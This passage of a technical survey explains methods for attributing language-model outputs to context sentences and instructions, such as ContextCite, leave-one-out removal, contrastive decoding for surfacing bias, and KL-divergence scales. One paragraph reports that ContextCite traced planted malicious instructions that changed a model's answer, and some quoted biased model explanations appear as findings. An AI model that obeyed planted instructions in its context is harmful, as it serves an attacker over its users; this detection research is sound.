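Developers may also want to know which sentence in a long context led to a particular claim. The simplest method removes one sentence at a time. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this, adds up the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the tokens of the original answer, and treats the sentence with the largest total as the most responsible.

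*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead removes a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average, and repeats this 32 times. Each time, it measures the probability of the original statement and converts it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, with a penalty that sets most sentences' weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, 32 runs were enough to trace a statement about Antarctica's weather mainly to two of 98 sentences.

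When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions that changed the model's answer, *ContextCite* ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. The influence was easier to find in these cases because it was large and came from one place.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a question-answering dataset that marks which sentence supports each answer. They report that it picked the marked sentence about 11% more accurately than the alternatives on average. But a model may already know the answer from training, in which case the marked sentence may have had no influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test influence more directly, by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much less likely the statement becomes.

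Overlapping instructions are a problem for both methods. Suppose two sentences in a system prompt both ask for French, and the model answers in French 99% of the time if either is present but 1% of the time if neither is. One-at-a-time removal gives each sentence a score of zero. Random removal sometimes deletes both, and a linear fit without the penalty would give each a score of 4.6. These scores add up to the correct effect of removing both, 9.2, but wrongly predict that removing just one would matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the fit on combinations that weren't used to fit it.

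Like a score for the final answer alone, *ContextCite* can miss influence that passed through earlier text. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the age.

### Amplification as a magnifying glass

A KL divergence of half a bit doesn't tell us what an instruction changed. Amplification can make the change readable. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, use it to compare two inputs that differ by a word or two. Their formula uses the difference between probabilities where the common formula uses logarithms:

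new probability ∝ p(first input) × e^(λ × (p(first input) − p(second input)))

This keeps the junk token's probability low without a mask. At λ = 5 in the four-token example, "Oh" rises to 75% while the junk token stays at about one in a thousand, because its two probabilities differ by less than 0.001. But the formula also barely magnifies the increase when a meaningful word's probability rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

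The researchers asked models to explain why an aspiring doctor failed "her" or "his" final interview. With ordinary greedy decoding, a T5 model gave nervousness as the reason for both. At λ = 50, it answered that she wore the wrong outfit and that he lacked the required skills and experience. In a similar test about software developers, the researchers compared common male names from the United States and Egypt. The share of T5's explanations for Egyptian names that raters considered biased rose from 10% without contrast to 45% at λ = 10. One of these explanations was that the man's accent made him "look like an immigrant".

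Yona and colleagues also measure an edit's effect by finding the smallest magnification, λ, at which the two inputs lead to clearly different continuations. A smaller λ means a stronger effect. By this measure, T5 was quite sensitive to changes in syntax.

Amplified text shows the direction of a difference but not how often the difference would appear in ordinary use. Like any other measure of influence, this one also needs a control that compares two equivalent wordings, since amplifying the difference between them could produce different stories too.

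### A common scale for strength

How much a given α changes the prediction depends on the instruction. If one instruction's shifts are all twice as large as another's, it needs only half the α to change the prediction by the same amount. The KL divergence between predictions is easier to compare across instructions. In the four-token example, going from α = 0 to α = 1 moves the prediction by 0.87 bits, more than the 0.50 bits that separate the predictions with and without the instruction.

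Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) ran into this problem in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, where they used amplification to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures. They amplified the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning. Six fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B reached a given failure rate at different values of α. When they instead plotted failures against the KL divergence from the original model, the six curves roughly coincided, across failure rates that varied by a factor of about 10,000.

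All six fine-tunes started from the same model and used the same prompt and definition of failure, and the task was a short piece of code. Nobody seems to have tested whether KL divergence also puts different instructions on a common scale. Papers that compare amplification strengths could still report the divergence alongside α, since they already have the predictions needed to calculate it.

### Influence without obedience, and obedience without influence

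A large shift may come mostly from style, as with the formal paragraph about Paris. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) found that the system prompt accounted for 43% of the variation in the similarity of models' outputs on grade-school mathematics, where models write out their reasoning in different ways. It accounted for only 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

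A tiny shift can change the answer. If an instruction lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the KL divergence is only about 0.001 bits, yet greedy decoding switches from "yes" to "no". Lowering it from 95% to 85% gives a divergence almost 90 times as large, but greedy decoding still answers "yes".

An instruction may also have no measurable influence because the model would have done the same thing anyway. If a chatbot is polite by default, deleting "Be polite" from its system prompt changes little, even though the chatbot follows the instruction in every conversation. The instruction's influence might appear only when a user asks the chatbot to be rude, and a test set without such requests would not reveal it. To measure how well the model follows the instruction, we have to check its answers against the instruction. Running the same check on answers generated without the instruction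 shows how much of the compliance depends on it.
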